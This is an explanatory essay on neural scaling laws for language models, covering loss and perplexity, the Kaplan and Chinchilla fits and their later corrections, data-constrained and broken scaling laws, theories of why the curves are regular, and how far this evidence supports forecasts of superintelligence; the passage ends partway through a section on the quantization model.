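# Predictable scaling of learning algorithms and what it implies for the path to superintelligence

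## The argument and the terms it uses

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Since 2017, researchers have found in experiments that the prediction error of language models falls along a smooth curve as developers give them more computation, data and weights. The curve is regular enough that they can estimate a large model's error from the errors of small ones. Many of them infer that AI will keep gaining ability at a steady rate, perhaps until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people or large organisations at nearly all intellectual work.

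That inference contains three claims: that prediction error, ability, and the date of superintelligence are each predictable. The evidence for the first is plentiful and precise, but that precision does not carry over to the other two, where the evidence is thinner and of a different kind.

### Training a language model

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes pretraining, the first stage of training. The developer starts with random weights and feeds the network a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model receives only the earlier tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts each weight slightly to make the true sequence a little more probable. Pretraining consists entirely of repeating this process over trillions of tokens,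 with no explicit instruction in concepts such as nouns or proofs.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes to train a model. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model tries tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After training, the developer or user can still devote computation to each question, for instance by letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This answer-time compute does not change the weights. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model access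 it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it.

In the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report that the later stages have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. The best-known scaling curves describe only pretraining.

Developers also improve the training recipe, meaning the methods, settings and data they choose. A better recipe achieves the same result with fewer operations, so researchers often multiply training compute by the efficiency gain and call the product effective compute.

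### Loss and perplexity

Loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to each correct next token. Lower is better. If a model assigns three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss on them is about 0.77, using natural logarithms.

| Probability of the correct token | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|
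| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 |
| **Average (the loss)** | **0.77** |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.77 gives a perplexity of about 2.15. A model that split its probability evenly between 2.15 tokens at every step, if that were possible, would have the same score. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, since a correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum before averaging.

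With logarithms to base 2, the same example comes to 1.11 bits per token. Greene explains that this is how many bits per token an ideal compression program would need to store the text with the model's help. Predicting text well and compressing it well are therefore the same skill. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), builds on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In Pachocki's account, most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus.

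To measure loss fairly, researchers use text that they kept out of training, called held-out data. The result still depends on which text they chose and how the model splits text into tokens, so a loss of 0.77 from one laboratory may not be comparable to a loss of 0.80 from another.

### Power laws

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Its graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that gives loss or another score as a function of model size, data or compute.

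The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay of 2020, worked through one such formula, which OpenAI's researchers had fitted to the GPT-3 family:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. A model with a thousand times the compute would have a loss of 1.24. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by a little over 10%, whatever the starting point, and halving the loss requires nearly two million times the compute.

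(Units matter in such comparisons. Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved the loss of its predecessor GPT-2, from about 3.3. But 3.3 is a base-2 figure, and the formula uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2 stood at about 2.3, so the fall was nearer a quarter.)

The word "steady" in the argument comes from combining this curve with growth in the inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a figure they call conservative. If that exponential growth continues and the formula holds, loss falls by the same proportion each year, about a tenth.

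The formula cannot hold at every scale, because it would eventually bring the loss down to zero, and no reader, human or machine, can be certain of every next word. Many scaling laws therefore include an irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much the scale increases.

### The argument in five steps

1. **Loss falls regularly with scale.** The evidence for this has to come from controlled experiments in which researchers vary size, data and compute and check the fitted curve on models they did not use to fit it.
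2. **Better recipes lower loss further.** Here one needs comparisons at equal compute, since a new model usually differs from the last in both budget and method.
3. **Lower loss brings broader capability.** Only measurements of what models can do will settle this, on tests and in real work.
4. **Inputs and recipes will keep improving.** This is a claim about chips, electricity, data, money and the productivity of researchers.
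5. **Nothing stops the process short of superintelligence.** No experiment on existing models can establish it directly. The case has to rest on theory, on trends and on the absence of a known barrier.

A regular curve for the first step does not prove the other four. Someone with a perfect formula for loss would still not know which abilities appear at which loss, or whether anyone will pay for the next thousandfold increase in scale. The argument also needs all five steps to hold, so a person who gives each an independent 80% chance should give the conclusion about a 33% chance.

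The fifth step needs a more precise definition of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times faster. It must do this across virtually all domains, which excludes programs that are superhuman only at Go or at predicting protein structures. They think a plateau at human level is unlikely, for reasons that have little to do with loss curves. Operators can copy software exactly, speed it up and let its copies share what they learn. On this view, millions of fast copies of a human-level system would together be something like a superintelligence, even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. The question is then whether anyone can sustain scaling for long enough, rather than whether scaling is sufficient.

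### Where the argument came from

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) supplies the historical premise. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In each case, building in human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

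This argument is about which kind of method to bet on, and it gives no curve or rate. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search with more compute fails in almost every serious domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs came from making the search more efficient. On that reading, the second step matters as much as the first. It is also unclear whether Sutton's lesson favours language models, because they learn from what people have already written, and Sutton ends the essay by asking for agents that make discoveries themselves. In an interview he published as *Dario Amodei*, Dwarkesh Patel described Sutton as unpersuaded by language models and tentatively paraphrased his objection as being that a system with the true core of human learning would not need so much data or so many custom-built training tasks. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew the opposite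 conclusion. He said that he had written down much the same hypothesis in 2017, listing seven things that matter, including raw compute, the amount and breadth of data, and an objective that can keep scaling, and that cleverness beyond these counts for little.

Gwern applied the general lesson to neural networks in the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern contrasted this with a weaker hypothesis, attributed to DeepMind at the time, that scale matters but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

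Gwern was responding to GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to. His explanation of why prediction should lead to such abilities is still the clearest defence of the third step. It measures loss in bits per character. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to around 5, learning words brings it to 3 or 4, and at about 2 the sentences start to make sense. After that, the gains are much smaller. Always getting "he" and "she" right instead of guessing lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits, and remembering that a character died ten sentences ago lowers it by far less. People score about 0.7. Gwern argued that to close the remaining gap, a model has to get right everything that depends on causality, logic and other people's motives, because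 nothing else is left to learn.

Gwern acknowledged that the reasoning shows that a model with low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but leaves open whether any feasible amount of text and compute would produce one. A model might instead use its capacity to learn more surface facts. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that this was not happening, and in a May 2022 follow-up Gwern wrote that the curves had not bent. A second difficulty is that if deep abilities lower the loss by only ten-thousandths of a bit, two models with nearly the same loss may differ greatly in the abilities people care about, which would make loss a poor measure of those abilities.

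OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2024), gave the version that reached the widest public in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of 23 September 2024. Altman wrote that deep learning had worked and "got predictably better with scale". In the passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*, Altman added that, "to a shocking degree of precision", more compute and data make the algorithm better at helping people solve hard problems. The loss curves have this precision, but Altman claimed it for usefulness. Altman also thought superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days", while allowing that it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is nearly fourteen, which puts the date anywhere from 2030 to 2038. No scaling law yields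 those numbers. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) contrasted Altman's confidence with an industry still arguing over whether AI, which made things up and was expensive to run, could deliver on its promises.

### The case against, and the case for acceleration

A sceptic can accept every published scaling curve and still doubt what it implies about superintelligence. A scaling law is a fit over a measured range, and Genewein and colleagues, who call such laws highly predictive within a limited range, also cite cases where simple ones break down. Even within the range, each further gain takes many times more compute than the last. A thousandfold increase in compute takes GPT-3's loss from 1.73 to 1.24, and a second would take it only to about 0.89. Low loss also matters only for the capabilities that come with it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi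 Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out that OpenAI's published losses barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models improved greatly through later training and reasoning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that in models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as it does at the frontier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Gwern had conceded much the same in 2020, when asking whether anyone had made a numerical forecast of where GPT-3's new abilities would arrive.

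These objections support different conclusions. The amount of input each gain requires is a reason to expect progress to slow, unless the inputs keep multiplying or the last bits are worth more than the first. The flat stretch in OpenAI's losses is evidence against loss as a measure of progress, but it doesn't support the hope that progress would stop when loss stopped falling.

A third group of researchers expects progress to speed up. Their main reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. Growth of this kind can be hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. An essay that Amodei published in January 2026 includes both the steady and the accelerating view. Lockwood's notes on the essay quote a "smooth, unyielding increase" in cognitive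 capabilities and also a feedback loop that might be one or two years from AI building its own successor unaided. Lockwood is wary of the first phrase and compares it to the way people kept reinterpreting Moore's law, a rule of thumb about progress in computer chips, so that it would still hold.

Some recent measurements do show acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found it in three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which use more computation on each answer. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from OpenAI's loss record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Neither finding shows that AI-assisted research is the cause, since more compute or a one-off change of method could produce the same acceleration. Genewein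 and colleagues also note that growth in finite systems usually meets some friction and flattens into an S-shaped curve long before it runs away. They do not know where that friction would set in for the automation of AI research, which has only just begun.

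## Experiments on loss, model size, data and compute

The evidence that loss falls regularly with scale comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers train many small models, varying the number of parameters (weights), the amount of text or the compute one at a time, and measure each model's loss on held-out data. They then fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the loss of a model too expensive to train more than once. If someone later trains that model, they can compare its actual loss with the prediction.

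### The first curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu ran this experiment in four fields for *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). In each field, they shuffled a large training set, took successive samples that roughly doubled in size, and searched for the model size that did best when trained on each sample. They scored all the models in a field on the same validation set. The work took about 50 years of processor time. In every field, the error fell as a power law in the amount of data, but the slopes were very different.

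| Task | Measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Language modelling, by character | Loss | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling, by word | Loss | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents and assumes that each power law continues that far. Language had the cleanest and flattest curves. Earlier theory had led the team to expect exponents of 0.5 or 1, and they could not explain why the measured ones were smaller.

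Better architectures moved the curve down without making it steeper. Two quite different network designs gave word-level curves with almost the same exponent. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, lowered the character-level curve by about 5% and barely changed its slope. If that holds generally, a better architecture or optimiser would lower loss by the same percentage at every scale, but wouldn't make loss fall faster with further scaling.

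Hestness and colleagues also expected the power law to hold only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 images per class, their image models did no better than guessing. With enough data, they expected the error to stop falling, though they had seen this only on toy problems. Even within the middle range, models trained on the largest samples had higher error than the power law predicted. The team took this as a sign of poor tuning, and larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap. This is sensible practice, but it means that the power law describes well-tuned models, and that the researchers partly used the power law itself to decide which models were well tuned.

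*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) reported similar experiments with the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss fell as a power law in each input when the others were plentiful. The exponent was 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, the last of these being close to the 0.048 in the GPT-3 formula. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data by about 6%.

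A network's shape had little effect on its loss. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by a few per cent. The loss was higher on text unlike the training text, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the loss on both kinds of text fell. They saw no bend in the trend at the upper end of their range, though they expected it to flatten eventually.

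### How to split a budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues favoured the larger model, recommending 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. Developers followed this advice with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

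Two years later DeepMind reached a different answer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens in three ways. First they trained each size of model for several lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest loss. Finally they fitted one formula to all the runs. All three methods suggested that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should increase by a factor of about 3.16. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter.

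"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice by using Gopher's compute budget to train a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This model, Chinchilla, had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large public text collection. It also answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The advice therefore held over a fairly long extrapolation, since the largest of the nine fixed budgets was about a two-hundredth of Gopher's.

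Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, for the difference between OpenAI's advice and their own. Developers normally lower the learning rate over the course of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, whatever its length. Versions of this explanation are still repeated, but Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that it accounts for little of the gap. They reproduced OpenAI's result and then corrected one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the advice changed as follows.

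| Setup | Exponent of best model size in compute | Growth in model size for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup, reproduced | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

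Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI left the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token, out of their compute estimates. This matters little for a large model, but the last layer accounts for most of the computation in a very small one. Their warmup, the period at the start of a training run when the learning rate climbs from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the whole ideal run of a small model. Small models needed extra text to get through it, so the best amount of text appeared to grow very slowly with compute, and the best model size very fast.

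The original exponent came from a nearly perfect straight line. The line accounts for 99.9% of the variation in best model size in the first row of the table and 99.7% in the last, so fit alone gave no reason to prefer the right one. The mistake was in how the team had treated the small models, and only further experiments could reveal it.

The 20-to-1 ratio has since held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differed by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula for the same architectures. The ratio stayed near 20 when they re-ran the analysis with each of three versions of the counts. They then deliberately multiplied all the counts by a constant, which shifted the ratio but kept it steady across compute budgets. Adding a constant to each count instead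 made the ratio drift as compute grew. An added constant distorts the counts of small models most, as did OpenAI's omission of the last layer.

A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget, but it does not account for the cost of using the model afterwards. Small models are cheaper to run, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train them far beyond this ratio for that reason.

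### The 2022 formula, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method gave the formula that most later work starts from:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

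Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six.

Training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, and adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.937. With ten times the compute, the developer could multiply both parameters and tokens by 3.16. The two terms would fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss to 1.865.

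Ten times the compute has lowered the loss by 0.072, a little under 4%. The next tenfold increase would lower it by 0.051 and the one after that by 0.036. So the gain is predictable and small, and each further one is smaller and costs ten times more. (Whether so small a change in loss can bring large gains in ability, as Gwern argued, is something this formula cannot settle.)

### How well anyone knows the constants

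Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI checked the formula. They did not have the original results, so they recovered 240 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts. Their fit to these points gave constants rather different from DeepMind's.

| | Published in 2022 | Re-fitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
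| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| With ten times the compute | 1.865 | 1.921 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The 2022 paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this mistake, which also explained their implausibly narrow error bars. Error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

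The two fits' predictions for Chinchilla differ by only 0.04, but their estimates of the lowest possible loss differ by 0.13, which is more than the gain from ten times the compute under either fit. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the lowest possible under the published constants, but only 0.16 above it under the re-fitted ones. These experiments therefore give a good estimate of the loss after the next increase in scale, but they don't reliably show how much further loss can fall.

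The re-fit also brought the formula into agreement with the other two methods, on a ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. For a fixed amount of compute, loss is lowest when α times the size term equals β times the data term. With the published constants, these products are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, so the formula implied using far more text than Chinchilla was trained on, about 70 tokens per parameter. With the re-fitted constants, both products are about 0.028, so Chinchilla's ratio is close to optimal.

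### When the text runs out

All these fits assume that the model sees each token once. The stock of human text is finite, though, and developers already train on some of it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on repeated data, with up to 9 billion parameters. They kept the 2022 formula and replaced the number of tokens with an effective number:

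effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and 15 is an approximate fitted constant. With four passes (R = 3), the text is worth 3.7 times its size in fresh text, nearly the full 4. With 16 passes it is worth about 10.5 times its size, and more repetition can't raise this above 16 times. In one direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion fresh tokens.

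A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. The formula leaves out this effect, called overfitting, and allows repetition to become useless but never harmful. Two papers from 2026 try to include it.

At Cornell University, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, let repeated tokens count in full and added a penalty:

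loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

P is one extra fitted constant. The penalty grows each time the text is repeated, and it grows faster when a large model is trained on a small amount of text. A longer version of the formula adds three exponents, and in it each extra pass increases the penalty by more than the previous one did.

Lovelace and colleagues then used each formula to choose the model size and number of passes over the data for a given budget, and trained the resulting models. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the 2022 formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, and the trained model had a perplexity of 20.4. Muennighoff and colleagues' version gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, for a perplexity of 19.3. The longer version of the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, for a perplexity of 17.7. This is a harder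 test than fitting old data, because the model has to be chosen before the results are known.

Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to prefer smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the base of the earlier team's formula, which had been taken from DeepMind's runs instead of fitted to the team's own. With DeepMind's constants, the formula accounted for only 71% of the variation in loss among the earlier team's single-pass runs. When Lovelace and colleagues re-fitted it to those same runs, it accounted for 99%. Both sets of runs used the same public collection of web text, so differences in tokens, text cleaning and training code were probably enough to make DeepMind's constants fit poorly.

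Changing the training recipe can also change the penalty. Weight decay is a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. Raising it to ten times its usual strength cut P by about 70%, but somewhat increased the loss on a single pass. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, it lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3. A laboratory short of text can therefore gain more from repeating its data than a curve from the standard recipe would suggest. However, the experiments stop at a billion parameters and 16 passes, and Lovelace and colleagues do not claim that their exponents hold for the largest models.

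Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, rebuilt the formula more thoroughly. The 2022 version goes to infinity as the data shrinks to nothing, although a model that has learned nothing still has a finite loss. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of about 10.4. Bryant and Liu call this baseline L₀ and keep the loss between it and the floor:

loss = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

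D is again the total number of tokens seen, and U is the number of unique tokens. The three parts of h represent too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. When h is small and the model sees each token once, the formula behaves much like the 2022 one.

The researchers compared the new formula with five other formulas on nine collections of training runs. In each test, they held out either the runs that used the most compute or those that used the most data, fitted the formulas to the rest, and measured the error on the held-out runs. The new formula did best in 16 of 18 tests. On the tenth of DeepMind's runs that used the most compute, its typical error was 0.8%, against 2.3% for the 2022 formula. That difference matters because ten times the compute lowers loss by less than 4%.

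The two 2026 formulas differ on overfitting. In Bryant and Liu's formula, overfitting depends only on model size and the amount of unique text, while in Lovelace and colleagues' formula it worsens with every pass through the text. At least part of this difference comes from which loss each team recorded. Bryant and Liu used the lowest loss at any point in a run, as if the developer had stopped training there, while Lovelace and colleagues used the loss at the end.

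### Curves with breaks

The line may not be straight even with fresh data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last third of their best runs and got three different slopes. They left this for later work, noting that even smaller models might be best at large compute budgets.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, allows for bends by proposing a curve made of several power laws joined smoothly at breaks. The curve can follow a score that stays flat before improving, or one that gets worse before improving. With enough segments it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues reported that a few breaks usually suffice and that the curve also extrapolates accurately.

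Later comparisons have been less favorable. In Bryant and Liu's test on DeepMind's runs, a version with two breaks was off by 6.7% on the runs that used the most compute, nearly three times the error of the plain 2022 formula. This may be partly because Bryant and Liu combined size, data and compute into a single input, as is usual. Whatever the formula, if a break lies beyond the largest model anyone has trained, results from existing models may give no sign of it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats extrapolations from such flexible curves as inherently uncertain and argues against reporting a single best fit.

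### Insurance, weather and physics

Power laws in data also appear far from language. In *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, Richman (2026) trained several kinds of model to predict how often drivers make insurance claims. For the best family, the error approached a floor with an exponent of 0.409, so each doubling of the data removed about a quarter of the remaining gap to that floor. Plain Transformers gained little from extra parameters and sometimes got worse, until Richman changed their design or gave them an additional training task. The exponent for data depended heavily on the kind of model, whereas Hestness and colleagues had found that architecture does not affect it.

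In weather forecasting, average error can follow a power law even when the errors for many individual quantities do not. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026) studied models that predict 71 atmospheric quantities six hours ahead. To forecast ten days, such a model repeatedly takes its own output as input, so its errors build up. The error pooled over all quantities followed a power law well, but for many single quantities the power law did not hold at the longer horizons. Loss on text is also a pooled error, averaged over every kind of token.

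Bryant and Liu's tests included simulations of fluid flowing through porous material. Their formula was again more accurate than rival formulas, but its typical error was about 17% on the most compute-intensive runs. The shape of the curve seems to carry over to other fields much better than the formula's precision does.

### How far a fit reaches

In one of the longest extrapolations on record for language models, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). But few groups can afford to check a prediction at full size, and those that can usually do it once. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and no tests at intermediate scales.

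OpenAI also used the same training method for GPT-4 as for the small models behind the prediction. Bryant and Liu state that a fit holds only for one family of architectures, one distribution of data and one training recipe, and that anyone who changes these should fit it again. Laboratories change all three from one generation of models to the next. A curve from this year's recipe can be accurate over a thousandfold range of compute and still give the wrong loss for next year's model. The predicted loss will most likely be too high, since developers adopt new recipes because they work better.

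These formulas also predict loss only on text like the training text. Bryant and Liu say their formula does not cover performance on tasks or any abilities that appear suddenly. Lower loss does not always mean better performance on a task. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and beat it in 51 of 57 exam subjects, but it did worse in college mathematics and formal logic.

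## Theories of why the curves are regular

A fitted curve describes only the range that researchers measured. Expecting it to continue requires a reason, such as a property of data or networks that produces a power law and still holds at larger scales. Researchers have looked for that property in the geometry of data, in how often predictions require different skills, and in the statistics of language. These theories all concern the excess loss, which is the part of the loss above the irreducible floor.

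### Dividing the data into finer cells

The geometric explanation comes from Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They start with a program that must approximate a smooth function of d variables, each between 0 and 1. The program cuts the space into small cubes with sides of length s and stores a flat, straight-line approximation in each. Filling the space takes s^(−d) cubes, and the number of parameters N grows with the number of cubes. The error inside a cube is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Since s is N^(−1/d),

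excess loss ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

Many neural networks also compute functions made of flat pieces, and cross-entropy behaves like squared error when the errors are small, so Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that the same formula applies to these networks. In the formula, d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary in ways that matter for the task. It can be far smaller than the number of raw inputs.

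Halving the side of every cell cuts the excess loss to a sixteenth. This takes 4 times as many parameters in two dimensions, but 2⁵⁰ times as many, or about 10¹⁵, in 50 dimensions. High-dimensional data therefore give a shallow curve, with an exponent of 0.08 for d = 50. Even an enormous increase in model size changes the resolution only modestly, which is the geometric reason to expect the curve to stay regular over many orders of magnitude. The theory would also explain why Hestness and colleagues found similar slopes for different architectures, since the dimension depends mainly on the data and the task.

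The formula works well in artificial settings. Sharma and Kaplan built random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 input features and trained "student" networks of increasing size to imitate them, and the exponents came out close to 4/d. Language models fit the formula much less well. Their exponent of 0.076 for model size implies about 53 dimensions, but measurements inside the models gave at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is only a minimum and a network can learn a function with some simple structure faster. However, a minimum of 0.044 is a weak constraint on the exponent. The mismatch is larger with the 2022 formula's exponent of 0.34, which was fitted with a floor on the loss and implies only about 12 dimensions.

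Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, separated two regimes, each of which can occur when either data or model size grows:

- In the **variance-limited** regime, one input stays fixed while the other becomes very large. With a fixed model and ever more data, for example, the model's loss settles towards a limit, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of data. The exponent is 1 whatever the data are like. The same holds for a network's width when the dataset is fixed.
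- In the **resolution-limited** regime, one input is so plentiful that only the other holds the model back. Extra data or parameters then go into dividing the data more finely, and the exponent is proportional to 1/d.

The exponents for language models are far below 1, which puts them in the resolution-limited regime. Bahri and colleagues found the link between exponent and dimension "less clear" on standard image collections than in artificial tasks. In their experiments, merging image classes into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images or switching to another collection changed it a lot, as one would expect if the structure of the inputs determines the exponent.

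Under the geometric theory, the curve can also end. A model can run out of data and overfit, or reach the floor set by randomness in the data. Sharma and Kaplan add that the data might be shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and very thin in others. A large enough model would finish dividing the wide directions and could then improve only by dividing the thin ones too. The dimension would then rise and the curve would presumably flatten, but results from smaller models would not show this in advance.

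### Skills in order of usefulness

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. A piece might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a method of addition. The paper also assumes that models learn the most useful pieces first, and that how often each piece is needed for prediction follows a power law.

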